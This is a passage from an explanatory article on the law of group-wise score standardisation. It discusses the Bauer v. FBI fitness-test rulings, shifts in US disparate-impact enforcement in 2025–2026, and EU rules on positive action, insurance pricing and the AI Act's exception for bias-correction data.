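| 300-metre sprint | 52.4 s | 64.9 s |

In that trial, 84.3% of men and 84.1% of women met the push-up minimum.

Bauer sued under both the general rule against sex discrimination and the 1991 ban. He won at first, when the trial judge applied a Supreme Court test of whether the employer would have treated the person differently "but for that person's sex". Bauer would have passed if he had been a woman.

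The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that approach for fitness tests. It reasoned that equally fit men and women perform differently because their bodies differ, so different numbers of push-ups can show the same fitness. An employer may set different standards if they reflect physiological differences and place an equal burden on both sexes. The court took this idea partly from an earlier case, in which judges had accepted that an airline could set higher weight limits for men than for women of the same height. Levin (2018), in *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, notes that no federal appeals court had directly considered such fitness standards before.

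The ruling is hard to reconcile with the ban's wording, since 30 and 14 are different cut-offs on the basis of sex. The court applied its equal-burden rule to both of Bauer's claims without separately explaining why the standards did not violate the ban.

The FBI won when the case returned to the trial court, the Eastern District of Virginia, as *Bauer v. Sessions*. The judge relied on pass rates of about 99% for both men and women between 2004 and 2012. Experts on both sides agreed that no equation converts a man's push-up count into an equivalent count for a woman, and that comparing percentiles was the only reliable method.

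Equal pass rates are weaker evidence than the judge suggested. Bauer argued that the men and women in the FBI's trial might not have been equally fit. The judge replied that pass rates would eventually have diverged if, say, the men came from the fittest 1% of men and the women from the fittest 20% of women. But if every later class had the same imbalance, the pass rates would stay equal. Push-up figures for the general public are better evidence because they don't depend on who joins the FBI. Among people in their thirties, the 60th percentile was 30 push-ups for men and 15 for women, which almost exactly matches the FBI's standards.

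The decision gives little help to an employer who wants to standardise a reasoning test by race, because the court relied on physical differences between men and women. It might help one who standardises applicants' vocal pitch by sex, but that employer would still have to show that equal z-scores mean equal levels of the quality the job needs. That can be true of a push-up test used to measure general fitness, but not of a strength test for the warehouse job described earlier, which needs the same strength from everyone.

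### When unequal outcomes are also unlawful

American law can also hold an employer liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that selects one group much less often without good reason. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971. According to the National Women's Law Center (2026), a worker first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less unjustified harm.

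In the running example, a raw cut-off of 60 gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.21, which exposes the employer to a disparate-impact claim. Group-wise cut-offs raise the ratio to 1 but break the 1991 ban. The employer's lawful options are to prove that the test is necessary for the job or to find a better one.

Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci* of a coming "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He was concerned that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to take race into account, when the Constitution restricts governments' ability to do that or require it.

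Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law:

- **April 2025:** President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability*.
- **September 2025:** the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) reports.
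- **December 2025:** the Justice Department dropped its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, as described in the National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026).
- **June 2026:** the department's legal advisers declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional.

That last opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests are job-related and would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. On that view, the employer in the running example could probably keep the raw cut-off of 60.

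The opinion does not bind the courts. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (July 2026) points out that employers still face disparate-impact liability under the federal statute and under state and local laws, so a rejected applicant can sue even if the EEOC will not. Federal agencies now put less pressure on employers to equalise outcomes, but adjusting scores to achieve this is still unlawful, because only Congress can repeal the 1991 ban.

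The changes also make the alternatives less certain. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance that encouraged employers to check AI hiring tools for adverse impact, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has removed it from its website. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to continue such checks. Stopping would be risky, because New York City, for example, requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates by sex and race, but does not require employers to correct the gaps they find.

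The opinion also criticises Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans, and the EEOC has proposed withdrawing its 1979 rule on such plans, according to the National Law Review. An employer defending group-wise standardisation as affirmative action would therefore have less support than before.

### Credit and insurance

The 1991 ban does not apply to American lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits. A lender that gave two applicants with the same income different scores because of their race would clearly risk a lawsuit. Federal rules also generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for certain loans such as mortgages, so they would have to infer race, with the errors described earlier. Disparate-impact rules are changing here too. A Harvard Law School tracker of federal changes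 lists a proposal by the housing department to rescind some of its own.

European insurers face a clearer rule for sex. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let them charge men and women different prices. Since December 2012, car insurers have not been allowed to charge a woman and a man with the same record different premiums because of their sex. Standardising mileage separately for women and men would tend to produce such a difference in premiums.

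### European employers

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Hickman and colleagues conclude that converting features based on a person's group is also unlawful in European hiring.

EU law allows some "positive action" for under-represented groups. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule that favoured women over equally qualified men, provided the employer considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

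Group-wise standardisation can resemble either rule, depending on how accurately the marks measure qualifications. Suppose group A is men and group B is women. With a group-wise cut-off of 0.5, a woman with a mark of 55 is selected and a man with 64 is rejected. If the marks are accurate, the adjustment resembles the Swedish rule. If the employer can prove that the test understates women's ability, it can argue that the woman is at least as well qualified, but it would still have to defend applying the adjustment automatically to everyone.

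European data protection law also makes it harder to adjust by race than by sex. It classes racial and ethnic origin, but not sex, as sensitive data, which organisations may use only under specific exceptions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

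That exception suits methods that need group labels only while developers build or test a model. Group-wise standardisation needs the label of every new applicant, so an employer who standardised by ethnicity would probably need another legal basis for using the data.
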